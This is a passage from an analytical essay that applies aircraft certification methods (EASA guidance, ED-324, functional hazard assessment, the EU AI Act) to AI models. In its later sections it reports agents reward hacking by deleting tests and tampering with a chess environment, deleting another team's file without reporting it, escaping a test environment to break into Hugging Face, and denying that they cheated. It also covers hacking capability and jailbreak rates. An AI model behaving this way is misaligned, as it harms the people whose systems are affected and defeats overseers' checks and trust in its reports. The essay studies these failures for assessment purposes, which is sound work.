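2. By chance, the test may have contained too few difficult approaches. Statistically, the developers can be 95% confident that the true average rate is below about 9.6 × 10⁻⁴. They round this up to 10⁻³, which amounts to a margin of 2 × 10⁻⁴.
3. A monitor examines the same images and withholds guidance that it considers wrong. If it misses 1% of wrong guidance, the rate falls to 10⁻³ × 10⁻² = 10⁻⁵.
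4. With one approach per hour, this is 10⁻⁵ per flight hour, which just meets the limit.

The monitor will sometimes withhold good guidance as well, so the analysts need a separate figure for loss of the function.

The margin in the second step is an allowance for what EASA calls the generalisation gap, the difference between the error during development and the error in operation. EASA asks for a bound on this gap. One formula comes from statistical learning theory:

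gap < √{[d × ln(2n/d) + ln(1/δ)] ÷ n}.

Here n is the number of training examples, δ is the accepted chance that the bound fails, and d (the VC dimension) measures how many different patterns the type of model could fit. A flexible model has a large d, and can match its training examples closely without learning anything that applies to new ones. With d = 10,000, n = 100,000 and δ = 0.05, the bound is about 0.55, which establishes only that the error rate in service is at most 55 percentage points higher than in training. Reducing the bound to 0.1 percentage points would take about 170 billion examples.

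EASA acknowledges that such bounds are often too loose for neural networks unless the developers have an unreasonable amount of data. In the meantime, it accepts bounds from testing, like the one in the example, which do not depend on the model's complexity but need a large test set. The 100,000 approaches must also be separate. If the developers had taken 100,000 images from only 200 approaches, the images within each approach would closely resemble one another. Even if guidance had been good on all 200, the test would only support a claim that the error rate is below about 1.5% per approach.

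### Correlated errors and misleading averages

The least well supported figure in the example is the monitor's 1% miss rate. The test produced only 80 cases of wrong guidance. Even if the monitor had caught all of them, the developers could be 95% confident only that it misses less than about 3.7%. At that rate, the result would be 3.7 × 10⁻⁵, well over the limit. To get more cases, the developers could insert artificial errors into good guidance and count how many the monitor misses. Suppose they do this across the whole test set and the monitor misses 1% on average.

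The average may still be misleading because the monitor and the network use the same camera. The next table covers a hypothetical case in which a low sun shining into the lens makes both less reliable.

| Conditions | Share of approaches | Network wrong | Monitor misses a wrong output | Wrong and missed, per approach in these conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low sun | 2% | 2% | 20% | 4 × 10⁻³ |
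| All others | 98% | 0.061% | 0.61% | 3.7 × 10⁻⁶ |
| Average | 100% | 0.1% | 1% | 8.4 × 10⁻⁵ |

Both averages are the same as in the original calculation, but multiplying them gives 10⁻⁵ when the true rate is more than eight times higher. The multiplication would be valid only if the monitor were equally reliable in the conditions where the network tends to go wrong. EASA tells applicants who rely on independent components to check that the components' errors are uncorrelated. A monitor that used satellite navigation would be better, because the sun would not affect it. In the brake example, engineers could separate two hydraulic lines by moving one, but two networks with separate hardware and code can still make the same mistake if they learned from similar images.

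A pilot who regularly lands towards the setting sun faces an error rate of 4 × 10⁻³ per approach, 400 times the limit. EASA tells applicants to account for the fact that such error rates are averages over all inputs. It also asks them to find the parts of the domain where errors are concentrated and change the design or restrict the system's use. In the example, excluding low sun would reduce the rate to 3.7 × 10⁻⁶ if the system or the pilot could reliably recognise the condition. EASA's request has much the same purpose as the limit risk for automatic landing, but its concept paper sets no numerical limit.

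A margin of this kind does not cover differences between the test data and actual flights. If the tests contained no snow-covered runways, a million more tests of the same kind would not show how the network handles snow. EASA therefore wants applicants to record data in service, set thresholds in advance, and check that their assumptions about the domain still hold. Applicants could compare the landing aid's guidance with satellite positions and radio beams, and investigate any large differences.

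In a footnote to the steps, EASA says that relating probability in machine learning to safety analysis is challenging and needs further investigation. This caution is justified. A large test and an independent monitor might produce a believable figure for a major condition. For a catastrophic condition, the same network would need a monitor that missed no more than one wrong output in a million, and the developers could not realistically show that a monitor was that reliable.

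### The draft standard ED-324/ARP6983

Since 2019, a joint committee of SAE International and EUROCAE, its European counterpart for aviation equipment, has been writing a standard for machine learning, which EUROCAE calls ED-324 and SAE calls ARP6983. It would fit between ARP4754, which covers whole systems, and the existing standards for software and hardware. Like EASA's paper, the draft follows a W-shaped process and uses the term "learning assurance".

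SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a set of slides for an FAA meeting, describes the committee's seventh draft. The first edition would cover only models that learn from labelled examples and stop learning before they enter service. It would also apply only up to level C, so applicants could not use it if the functional hazard assessment resulted in level A or B. Bezzecchi and colleagues report that the committee could not agree on initial guidance for those levels.

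According to one slide, the standard takes a performance-based approach because safety in machine learning is "synonymous with performance at thresholds and error acceptance". This means that the developers set a required level of performance and an acceptable error, and a model that meets both counts as safe enough. The same slide describes a deployed model as software that is either correct and qualified or incorrect and not qualified. The two statements are compatible if "correct" means that the model meets its threshold. A wrong output within the accepted error would then not count against the model, whereas EASA's method would count it towards the probability of a failure mode.

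As a general claim about safety, the statement is wrong. A cruise-level network can match its reference algorithm perfectly and reproduce a flaw in it. Collision avoidance equipment that performs as designed will still cause some near collisions. But the committee's statement concerns the machine-learned component, and the standard would leave the aircraft's functional hazard assessment in place. If that assessment identifies every dangerous output and sets a sensible threshold for each, performance at those thresholds is a reasonable test of the component. Most of the safety argument then depends on choosing the right thresholds, and the performance tests cannot check that choice.

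The first edition also excludes human factors, a serious gap for functions that are acceptable only because a pilot makes the decision. If a cruise-level network is right 999 times in 1,000, a pilot has little reason to check the next suggestion closely, so better performance can weaken the scrutiny that justified the low rating. The committee has set up a group to work on human factors, and 25.1302 would still apply to the installed equipment. EASA's concept paper covers human factors at length and does not accept systems that people could come to rely on too heavily to oversee.

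The FAA is concerned that the draft concentrates on how developers work and pays too little attention to the finished model. EASA worries that the draft will arrive too late to support European rulemaking. The first SAE ballot closed in April 2025 with about 1,800 comments, and the committee was then aiming to publish in June 2026. That month, *AI-based Tooling* (2026), a presentation from ELISA, a project on using Linux in safety-critical systems, gave the end of 2026 as the planned publication date.

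### EASA's proposed rules and language models

EASA's concept papers are not binding. In November 2025, the agency responded to the European Union's AI Act of 2024 by publishing NPA 2025-07, a formal proposal for detailed specifications on trustworthy AI. The proposal covers systems that assist people (Level 1 in EASA's scheme) or cooperate with them under human oversight (Level 2). A second proposal will apply the general specifications to particular areas of aviation, according to AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*.

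EASA released a proposed Issue 03 of its concept paper on 3 June 2026. The additions include Level 3, or advanced automation, in which people may supervise remotely or not be present at all (EASA, 2026). The table compares all four documents.

| Document | Techniques covered | Language models | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| EASA concept paper, Issue 02 | Learning from labelled examples, with some first objectives for learning without labels | Left for a later issue | Published in March 2024 |
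| ED-324/ARP6983, seventh draft | Learning from labelled examples only | Not in the stated scope | Publication planned for the end of 2026 |
| NPA 2025-07 | Learning with or without labels | EASA plans to add generative AI later | Comments closed in March 2026; EASA had not yet responded in September |
| EASA concept paper, proposed Issue 03 | Adds learning by trial and error, and systems that reason from stored knowledge | Included, with limits on criticality | Comments closed on 12 August 2026 |

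Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation* reports the plan to extend the proposed rules to generative AI. According to an online commentary on its opening chapters, *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), Issue 03 covers AI built for specific jobs in defined contexts and excludes artificial general intelligence because authorities cannot certify it at present. The commentary says the paper does include large language models, and cautiously allows ready-made ones if the function is not too critical and the applicant evaluates their performance carefully.

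The commentary also describes a new allowance for net safety benefit. If an applicant shows that an AI system makes flying safer overall, EASA could lower the required assurance level by one step, though never for the most catastrophic conditions or below a fixed minimum. This has some precedent, since authorities already accept collision avoidance equipment for its net benefit. But a lower assurance level means less work to find errors in the system, including errors that cause new accidents. EASA should therefore ask applicants to estimate the accidents a system would cause as well as its net benefit.

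An applicant who uses a language model still has to define a function and a domain. One of the sample applications in Issue 02 listens to air traffic control and suggests a radio frequency, which the pilot accepts or rejects. If a language model did that job, the developers could compare each suggestion with the frequency the controller gave, count the mistakes and decide which are dangerous. Another sample, a virtual co-pilot that converses with the pilot and shares decisions, would be much harder to test in this way because many replies could be acceptable. EASA (2026) suggests that authorities begin by asking what task a system is meant to support, what decisions it may influence, what the limits of its domain are, and what it should not be used for.

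## A general-purpose AI model assessed for function and for failure

EASA's questions about a system's task and the limits of its domain have short answers for a network that recommends cruising altitudes, but no obvious answers for a general-purpose AI model. The same model can draft a letter, repair a program or break into a computer network. Anyone who wants to assess it for function and failure, as in aircraft certification, must first write down what it is for.

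### Two attempts at a statement of intended function

A developer might start with this:

> The model answers questions and carries out tasks that users describe in writing.

Almost anything the model does fits that description, so an assessor can check little more than whether it responds. A more careful developer could add that the model answers accurately, stays within limits users set, and declines requests likely to cause serious harm. The assessor could then look for wrong answers, broken limits and harmful help. But the statement doesn't specify which questions to test, and a model that answers 95% of one set correctly may do much worse on another. The statement also doesn't describe the users, so the assessor cannot tell what decisions they will base on an answer or whether they could spot a wrong one.

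Khlaaf (2023), in *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, regards the lack of a defined range of operating conditions as the main obstacle to assessing general models, because it leaves too many applications, and so too many risks, for anyone to evaluate. Khlaaf proposes writing an operational design domain for each application and assessing the risks within it.

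Suppose a company wants to use the model for software maintenance. Its statement could read:

The agent fixes reported bugs in the company's billing program. It receives a bug report and a copy of the code, and it returns a proposed change with a list of the tests it ran. It may edit the code and run the tests in that copy, but it may not alter the tests, delete files it did not create, or connect to any other system. If it cannot fix a bug within these limits, it stops and reports why. A programmer reads every change before the company uses it, but relies on the agent's list instead of running the tests again.

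| What the assessor wants to know | Statement for the whole model | Statement for bug fixing |
|---|---|---|
| Does it do the job? | Scores on whatever questions the assessor picks | Share of past bugs fixed, according to tests the agent has not seen |
| Does it keep within its limits? | Only the limits that a particular user happens to set | Number of altered tests, deleted files and outside connections |
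| How bad is a mistake? | Depends on an unknown user | Wrong charges on customers' bills, or the loss of a colleague's work |
| Will people catch mistakes? | Unknown | Trials in which programmers review changes, some with planted mistakes |
| Which cases represent normal use? | No agreed population of tasks | The company's own bug reports |

The last sentence of the statement is important but easy to leave out. The programmer relies on the list of tests, so a false entry could let a faulty change through. Without the last sentence, the assessor might treat a false entry as merely clumsy writing.

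Even a good statement of intended function can leave it unclear what counts as working. *The Fallacy of AI Functionality* (Raji, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) considers three definitions of functionality and finds all of them incomplete. Fitness for the intended use fails as a definition when the use is impossible, such as identifying criminals from their faces. Matching the seller's claims is too weak, because the seller may choose a specification that does not solve the buyer's problem. Meeting the expectations of everyone affected is too broad, because it takes in most of AI ethics. The second weakness resembles that of the A320's spoiler logic, which met a badly chosen requirement. An assessor of AI would therefore need an aviation authority's power to reject a vague or unsuitable statement.

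### Three behaviours under different specifications

People tend to call it a malfunction when a model invents a false answer, misuse when it skilfully completes a harmful request, and misalignment when it cheats to pass a task's test. In aircraft terms, each behaviour can move to a different category when the specification changes.

An invented answer is a defect in a legal research tool but not in a tool for writing fiction. Like a neural network's wrong altitude, such a defect is more naturally called an error or a shortfall in fault-free performance than a failure in the FAA's sense. Khlaaf uses a broader engineering definition of failure that includes the inability to perform within specified limits, so the same answer would be a failure if the specification set a limit on accuracy. The *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)* (2024) also classifies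 product functionality problems as malfunctions. These differences in terminology are harmless as long as the assessor records the effect, which is that somebody may act on false information.

The classification of a harmful request depends on who is asking and what the developer has promised, even if the model's actions are identical. If a company hires a security tester to attack its network and the tester uses the model, a successful break-in is the intended function. If a thief asks for the same help and the developer has stated only that the model carries out users' tasks, the model has again performed as intended. This is capable behaviour, meaning that the model competently does what someone asked or trained it to do, without malfunctioning. But if the developer has stated that the model declines seriously harmful requests, the thief's success means that a safeguard did not perform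 as intended.

Cheating depends most directly on the specification, because the word implies a rule or purpose. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) defines reward hacking, the technical term for cheating, as satisfying a task's checks while violating its intent. Suppose the company tells its agent only to make the tests pass, and the agent deletes the failing test. The agent has followed that instruction, but under the longer statement above it would have broken an explicit limit.

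Testers define cheating differently. The UK government's AI Security Institute counts actions as cheating if they go outside a task's scope or the rules explicitly prohibit them. NIST, the American standards institute, includes cases in which an agent solves a task with information the test's designers didn't intend it to have. An agent that finds the solution in a public archive that nobody had prohibited it from using would be cheating by NIST's definition, but might not be by the AI Security Institute's.

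The training reward acts as a further, implicit specification. Developers often train agents by rewarding results, and if an automatic check decides the reward, a trick that fools the check is rewarded as much as honest work. An agent that cheats may therefore be doing what its training rewarded, though not what the developer wanted. *You cannot allow an AI to break the law* (Ward, 2026) describes a Palisade Research experiment that told models to win at chess against a program too strong for them to beat. OpenAI's o3 tampered with the game's environment in 88% of its runs. Ward comments that "Nothing malfunctioned", which is fair only if the specification was to win by any means, rather than by playing chess.

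| Behaviour | Under a loose specification | Under a specification with limits | Effect in both cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invents an answer | "Writes plausible text": works as intended | "Answers accurately": an error that could cause a failure condition | Somebody acts on false information |
| Completes a harmful request | "Carries out users' tasks": capable behaviour | "Declines seriously harmful requests": a safeguard has not performed as intended | An intruder gets into the network |
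| Deletes a failing test | "Makes the tests pass": works as intended | "Fixes the bug without altering tests": a breach of a stated limit | The bug stays in the billing program |

The last column is the same under either specification. An assessor should therefore list and grade the effects before deciding what to call the behaviour, as analysts do in a functional hazard assessment. Otherwise a developer could keep harmful behaviour out of the analysis by describing the function loosely. A ban on all safety effects, like the one for entertainment screens, would be unworkable for an AI model, but particular effects could be banned, such as unauthorised access to other people's computers.

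### Capable behaviour on a cyber range

The clearest recent evidence of capable behaviour comes from a cyber range, a simulated computer network used to measure hacking skill. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy*, published by Britain's AI Security Institute in December 2026, reports results from the institute's hardest range. The range imitates the network of an invented company that does sensitive research. Unlike earlier ranges, it has no weakness planted by the designers for the models to find.

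The institute asked three OpenAI models to compromise the network without human help. Constantin (2026) reports the median times and costs in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*.

| Model | Completed runs in which it succeeded | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |
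| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | Not applicable | Not applicable |

Both Astra models formed hypotheses, ran experiments and built their own tools, which the AI Security Institute had not seen on its ranges before. The improvement was fast. The institute reports that in April, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete an easier range with a planted weakness, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts.

GPT-6.2 Astra did not malfunction in these runs. The researchers asked it to carry out a break-in, and it did so every time. An assessor looking only for malfunctions would record only that the model is very dependable.

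Twelve runs are enough for a useful conclusion here because a small test can detect a dangerous ability when the model succeeds often. If the model's true success rate on this network were below 78%, it would have had less than a 5% chance of succeeding twelve times in a row. Even a single success would have shown that such an attack was possible. Twelve runs would be far too few for most claims about safety, because detecting a rare failure takes thousands of trials.

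The result applies to the model under the test conditions, several of which made the attack easier. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that no security team was watching the network, and that a configuration mistake gave the models more initial access to internal systems than the AI Security Institute had planned, though it did not give them login details. The simulated network was also smaller than most real ones. Most importantly, the institute had switched off the safeguards that OpenAI applies in public use, and its *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) states that the results do not reflect performance with those safeguards in place.

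The institute calls the results "a floor, not a ceiling", because the models can probably do more than this range required. That is a sensible reading of the models' capabilities, but the results don't show how often a member of the public could get such help. That depends on the safeguards and has to be tested separately.

### How often agents cheat

In the same week, the AI security company Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public tracker of its safety tests. It gives the share of runs in which each of 20 models cheated on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, adds that the scenarios belong to 11 environments and that Gray Swan ran each variant five times. Cheating includes tampering with the scoring, reaching a goal in a way that defeats its purpose, and crossing a boundary. In one scenario,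 an agent had to free up space in a storage area that several teams shared. It deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using and finished without filing a report.

| Model | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% each |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
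| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

The Claude and Grok figures come from a Ukrainian news report, InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026).

The differences between models are far too large to be noise, but a low average can include a high rate in one scenario. GPT-6.2 Astra's average of 0.8% over 25 scenarios could mean that it cheats in 0.8% of runs in every scenario, or that it cheats in 20% of runs in one scenario and never in the others (20% ÷ 25 = 0.8%). In the second case, a company whose work resembled that one scenario would face a much higher risk than the average. The limit risk addresses this problem in automatic landing, and an assessor of AI would want the results for each scenario for the same reason.

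Repeating scenarios does not make up for having only 25 of them. Even if the 25 were a random sample of a company's tasks and the model never cheated, one could be 95% confident only that fewer than about 11% of the company's tasks would lead it to cheat.

Rates from other settings are quite different. In July 2026 the British institute published a study of cheating in its own hacking tests. *最新安全评估报告* (茄子, 2026), a Chinese news report on the study, gives rates of attempted cheating from 7.8% for Claude Mythos Preview to 14.1% for GPT-5.4 (67 of 475 tests). The institute treats its figures as lower bounds because the automated monitor that read the records may have missed some cases.

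Whether a model cheats also depends on the agents it works with. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with 20,111 agents based on six leading models. The agents shared a record of their teammates' submissions. When Vaid told them that work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33% cheated in the first round, before there was anything in the record to copy. Of those that saw a teammate's cheat succeed, 94% cheated. In networks of 256 agents, the rate was 44% among agents with a cheating neighbour and 2% among the rest.

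So a cheating rate is specific to a model in a particular setting, much as an automatic landing system's risk is specific to a set of winds and runways. Vaid's results also undermine any calculation that treats agents as independent. If an agent cheats 2% of the time alone, a team of them may cheat at a very different rate, because one cheat in the shared record can affect them all.

### What the two questions add

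GPT-6.2 Astra had the lowest cheating rate in Gray Swan's tests and succeeded in every run on the institute's hardest range. Combining these results into one score for safety or reliability would lose the most important information. The low cheating rate is good news for a company that wants its bugs fixed honestly, but the success on the range is a reason to be careful about who can use the model and for what. Low cheating does nothing to reduce that concern and might increase it, because an agent that does the job properly is also more useful to a criminal.

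The main argument for assessing function and failure separately is that assessors can then examine capable behaviour without first having to call it a fault, and a developer cannot present evidence of reliability as evidence of suitability. Conversely, strong safeguards against harmful requests do not show that the model fixes bugs well.

Khlaaf draws much the same distinction, starting from safety engineering. Khlaaf argues that intended behaviour can itself cause harm, so AI developers confuse a requirement with a safety property when, as often happens, they treat a system as safe if it does what people intend. In Khlaaf's example, a self-driving car is required to get into the correct lane before a turn. It could do this perfectly by cutting in front of other drivers, so it also needs a safety requirement not to cross into a lane if that would make another road user accelerate, brake or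 corner at more than 2 metres per second squared. Assessors find the second requirement by asking what harm the car could do while fulfilling the first.

Khlaaf's framework takes the operational design domain from automated driving and recommends an American military standard, MIL-STD-882E, as the basis for assessing risk. It does not come from the aircraft rules, but it resembles them closely enough that its case for a domain and a risk assessment for each use also supports applying aviation's approach to AI.

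Raji and colleagues give more qualified support. They reviewed 283 reported cases of harm from 2012 to 2021 in which the technology itself had failed. In Michigan, for example, an automated system wrongly accused more than 20,000 people of unemployment fraud. They complain that scholars and policymakers worry about AI that works "too well" when many products do not work at all. They argue that a product that does not work has no place on the market, so there is no need to weigh its costs and benefits.

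Their ordering of the questions is still sound. An agent that cheats in most of its runs, as Gemini 3.8 Flash did, is unsuitable for unsupervised bug fixing, and a buyer can conclude this without explaining why it cheats. *To Be, Or Not To Be?* (2024) extends the argument to products sold for impossible tasks, arguing that rules about functionality would catch many of them without naming them. Aircraft-style rules would do the same, since no design can be suitable for an impossible function.

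The suggestion that fears of highly competent AI are premature was reasonable in 2022, but it no longer holds for hacking, now that models can break into a hardened network for $168. A framework that assessed only whether AI works would now give such a model the highest rating.

People also disagree about whether misuse counts as a functional failure. Raji and colleagues count a system as not functioning properly if its designers could have prevented a foreseeable misuse with instructions, warnings or error messages and did not. One of their examples is a police department in Las Vegas that used unsuitable photographs in almost half of its facial recognition searches in one year. Calling this a functional failure is useful in law, because consumer protection authorities already act against products that do not work. The label also fits the Las Vegas searches, because bad photographs produce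 bad matches. It fits much less well when the misuse succeeds. If the model helps a thief get into a network, it has not performed poorly, and improving its performance would make matters worse.

### No bounded function

The most obvious objection to applying aircraft certification methods to AI is that a general-purpose model has no particular function, whereas an aircraft system has one. On this view, the statement of intended function for bug fixing describes the company's product and leaves the underlying model unassessed.

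It is best to approve each use of a general-purpose model rather than the model itself. For a bug-fixing agent, an authority or a company's own safety department would examine the agent together with its instructions, permissions and human reviewer, and approve that combination. Any other use would need separate approval. The amount of work could depend on how severe the effects of failure would be, as it does in aviation, so an agent that only suggests titles for reports would need very little. *No Trust without regulation!* (2023) likewise treats defining the risks and operating context as a precondition for qualifying critical AI systems. It also warns that testing remains difficult because these systems have so many possible states that it is hard even to define what covering them would mean.

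Approving a model for a particular use limits risk only to the extent that barriers keep the model within that use. Forbidding the agent to connect to other systems does not prevent it from doing so. In the British institute's July study, a configuration mistake made one task impossible to complete as intended. The model kept looking for a solution and eventually ran code that reached internet services outside the institute's systems, which set off a security alert but did no damage. An assessor should therefore ask for limits enforced by ordinary software, such as giving the agent a copy of the code on a machine with no network connection. Such limits give the model much less opportunity to do harm by hacking, although the assessor still has to check whether it could defeat them.

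This reply does not work for a chat service open to everyone. The developer can't list all the uses, so any ability users can reach is in effect part of the service's function. Somebody therefore has to assess the dangerous abilities of the model itself, whatever purpose the developer states. The aircraft rules don't show how to do this, because no authority has to approve an altimeter that can also fly the aircraft.

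### Deliberate misuse

Paragraph 25.1302 excludes malicious acts by pilots, but an AI developer cannot assume that every user means well. If malicious users are the main danger, the rule seems to omit the most important case for AI.

The objection is correct about the rule, but aviation can rely on the exclusion partly because it controls who sits in the cockpit. Limits on access serve a similar purpose for AI. Thesis9 reports that OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra with tighter safeguards on risky security work and reserved a more permissive version for approved users, whom it continues to monitor. In the terms used here, OpenAI has created two products from one model. An assessor could accept network attacks as part of the intended function of the version for vetted security testers, and treat the same behaviour as a serious failure condition in the public version.

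Such limits need a different kind of evidence from equipment that merely wears out. Gray Swan measures how often an attack gets past a model's safeguards in one attempt. For requests about chemical weapons, the figure for GPT-6.2 Astra is 1.4%. A failure rate of 1.4% per attempt sounds low, but attackers can try again. If attempts were independent, the chance of at least one success in 50 would be

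1 − 0.986⁵⁰ ≈ 0.51.

Real attempts are not independent, and the developer may close an account long before the fiftieth attempt. But attackers look for a safeguard's weak points, unlike the weather an aircraft meets, so the average over many attempts can badly understate the danger. The assessor should use the most effective known attack and assume that others will learn it. Safeguards also depend on the developer keeping control of the model, because limits on access have little effect once anyone can download it and run it privately.

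Restricting access can also hinder the people who defend networks, because they need the same skills as attackers. The risk induced by collision avoidance equipment falls largely on the people it protects. With hacking, one company may benefit while another is harmed, so a net benefit would be a weaker justification.

### Behaviour that differs under test

A language model may behave well in a test but not in use, because it responds to everything in the text it receives, including signs that the task is artificial. A brake valve, by contrast, behaves the same way whether or not an inspector is present. The interim international report cautions that problems with functionality may appear only in realistic settings, or take a different form there. If the difference between test and use is large, tests provide much less evidence for answering both aircraft questions, about function and about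 failure.

Making tests more like real work is part of the answer. The four aviation authorities ask that crews in a trial not know which failures they will meet. Similarly, an AI assessor can draw tasks from a company's old bug reports and remove anything that marks them as a test. Efroni's method helps detect cheating by building a recognisable opportunity to cheat into each task, so that a program can reliably detect whether the agent took it, without a person or another model having to judge. Asking the agent whether it cheated is less reliable, since models in the British institute's study did not always admit to cheating when the researchers asked.

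Testing alone can't establish how the agent will behave in service, because an assessor can never be sure of having removed every clue that it is being tested. The company should also record what the agent does in service and compare it with the test results, as EASA wants applicants to do for neural networks. For the worst cases, it should rely on barriers that work however the model behaves. An agent without permission to delete other teams' files can't delete them, whether or not it can tell a test from real work. These measures reduce the dependence on test results, but nobody can prove that behaviour in tests will carry over to service. That is reason enough to refuse approval for a use in which the model's good behaviour is the only protection against a catastrophe.

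### No defensible probabilities

Khlaaf argues that methods such as fault trees do not suit AI, because they assume that parts fail at random and at known rates. A model's mistakes are systematic and depend on its input. A failure rate such as 10⁻⁹ per hour would be meaningless for a general-purpose model, and publishing one might give false confidence.

This is a good objection to copying the table of probabilities, but not to copying the structure. The aircraft rules don't use a failure rate for conventional software or for pilots' errors. Khlaaf's own framework keeps rough bands of likelihood. One sample entry rates biased output from a language model as "critical" in severity and "occasional" in frequency, where "occasional" means between one in ten and one in a thousand.

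When a model's use is bounded, testing can establish modest limits on its failure rate. If the company ran its agent on about 3,000 independent bug reports and found no altered tests, it could be 95% confident that the agent alters tests on fewer than one in 1,000 reports of that kind. That limit would be useful if a failure wastes an hour of a programmer's time, but not if the consequence must almost never happen. In that case, the assessor can apply the fail-safe principle and ask for a design in which no single wrong action by the agent is catastrophic. For the shared storage area, this could mean keeping deleted files for a month, or requiring the team that owns a file to confirm its deletion.

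A fault tree can still help assess an AI agent, as long as the analyst doesn't invent failure rates for it. The analyst puts the loss of another team's work at the top of the tree and finds that one decision by the agent is enough to cause it, which is a reason to change the design whatever the probability. Adding a second agent to review the first helps little if both are copies of one model, because they are likely to make the same mistakes.

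### Greater capability and greater severity

An improved hydraulic pump fails less often, and each failure does about as much harm as before. An improved AI model may make fewer mistakes but do far more damage with each one. The British institute has warned that cheating could have greater consequences as models become more capable, even if they cheat at the same rate, according to The Decoder, a technology news site. More capable models may also cheat in ways that are harder to detect.

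A simple illustration shows how a falling rate can mislead.

| Model (illustrative) | Tasks | Cheats in | Average cost of each cheat | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older | 1,000 | 8% of tasks | $100 | $8,000 |
| Newer | 1,000 | 0.8% of tasks | $10,000 | $80,000 |

The newer model is ten times as honest but causes ten times as much harm. Something like the second row happened in July 2026. According to InternetUA, a group of OpenAI agents got out of a controlled test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, while looking for the answers to a test of hacking skill. A less capable agent with the same disposition to cheat would have stayed inside the test environment.

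The objection applies most strongly to an assessor who grades severity once and afterwards checks only the failure rate. Boeing made a similar mistake when it extended MCAS to low speeds without changing the overall severity rating. An assessor can avoid this mistake by basing the rating on the model's capabilities and permissions, and repeating the functional hazard assessment whenever either changes. For the bug-fixing agent, replacing GPT-5.6 Sol with GPT-6.2 Astra would then count as a new design even if the company changed nothing else, because GPT-6.2 Astra always got through the institute's range and GPT-5.6 Sol never did.

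This would be expensive, because OpenAI released those two models about four months apart, whereas aircraft designs stay in service for decades. A company could save some of the work by restricting the agent's permissions so tightly that a more capable model could do no more harm than the old one. Before each upgrade, it would test the new model against those restrictions on an isolated copy of its billing program. If the restrictions held, the earlier severity ratings could stand. If the new model got past them, the company should keep the older model in service until it had rebuilt them.

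## How present rules for general-purpose AI separate capability from malfunction

The European Union's AI Act would impose few duties on a company whose agent fixes bugs in billing software, because it does not class software maintenance as a high-risk use. The developer of the underlying model may have much heavier duties. The Act's rules for high-risk systems start with a stated purpose, as the aircraft rules do, while its rules for the most advanced general-purpose models start with what the model can do.

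### Intended purpose and high-risk systems

In the Act, a system's intended purpose is the use that its provider (normally the developer) intends, including the context and conditions of that use. The provider's instructions, technical documents and advertisements all count as evidence of that purpose, so a company gains little by stating a narrow purpose in the manual and advertising a broader one.

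High-risk uses include screening job applicants, marking exams and assessing people's creditworthiness. The provider of a system for any of these uses must identify and reduce the risks from its intended use and from reasonably foreseeable misuse. The system must also be suitably accurate and robust, and people must be able to oversee it.

Suppose a company trains a program on a customer's past hiring decisions and sells it to rank applicants for warehouse jobs. The program might misread some CVs, which is a problem of accuracy. It might also read every CV correctly and still reproduce the managers' old preference for men. The provider must also address that discrimination, as a risk of the intended use. Section 25.1301 alone would not cover a comparable harm, because it places no requirement on the stated function.

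The Act set August 2026 as the start date for most of these duties, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying those for the listed uses until as late as December 2027.

A company that turns a general-purpose chat service into a tool for ranking applicants takes on a provider's duties. This resembles approving each use of a general-purpose model separately, but it covers only high-risk uses, and for most of them the provider assesses its own system.

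### Systemic risk and the Code of Practice

A general-purpose model has no single purpose to assess, so the Act's strictest duties for these models depend on systemic risk. Such a risk is specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models, has a significant impact on the EU market, and can spread at scale through products built on those models. The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. The developer must then evaluate the model, assess and reduce the systemic risks, report serious incidents, and protect the model against theft. According to SCL's *EU General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available* (2025), the rules would apply from 2 August 2025, with enforcement from 2026 for new models and 2027 for existing ones.

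The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, part of a Code of Practice completed in July 2025, describes one way to comply with the EU AI Act. Signing the Code is voluntary, but Gilbert + Tobin, an Australian law firm, notes that developers who do not sign must show how their other measures meet the Act. The Code's legal role is much the same as that of an FAA advisory circular.

Every developer that signs the Code must assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks or accidents; large-scale cyberattacks; harmful manipulation; and loss of control, in which people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. As CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, explains, developers must also look for sources of risk beyond a model's capabilities. The Code groups these sources under three headings, and the right-hand column applies them to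 the bug-fixing agent.

| Source of risk | Examples in the Code | Possible example in a bug-fixing agent |
|---|---|---|
| Capabilities (what the model can do) | Hacking, long-term planning, evading human oversight | It could break into another company's network |
| Propensities (what it tends to do) | Misalignment, inventing information, unreliable performance, colluding with other models | It alters tests to make them pass |
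| Affordances and conditions of use | Access to tools, level of human oversight, number of users, ease of removing safeguards | It has an internet connection and nobody checks its work |

These sources often matter only in combination. For an agent to break into an outside network without instructions to do so, it must try, have the skill to succeed, and have a connection. Suppose an older agent with an internet connection tries in 5% of runs and succeeds in 0.1% of its attempts, while a newer one tries in 0.5% of runs and succeeds in 90% of its attempts. With these illustrative figures, the chances of a break-in per run are

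0.05 × 0.001 = 5 × 10⁻⁵ for the older agent, and
0.005 × 0.9 = 4.5 × 10⁻³ for the newer one.

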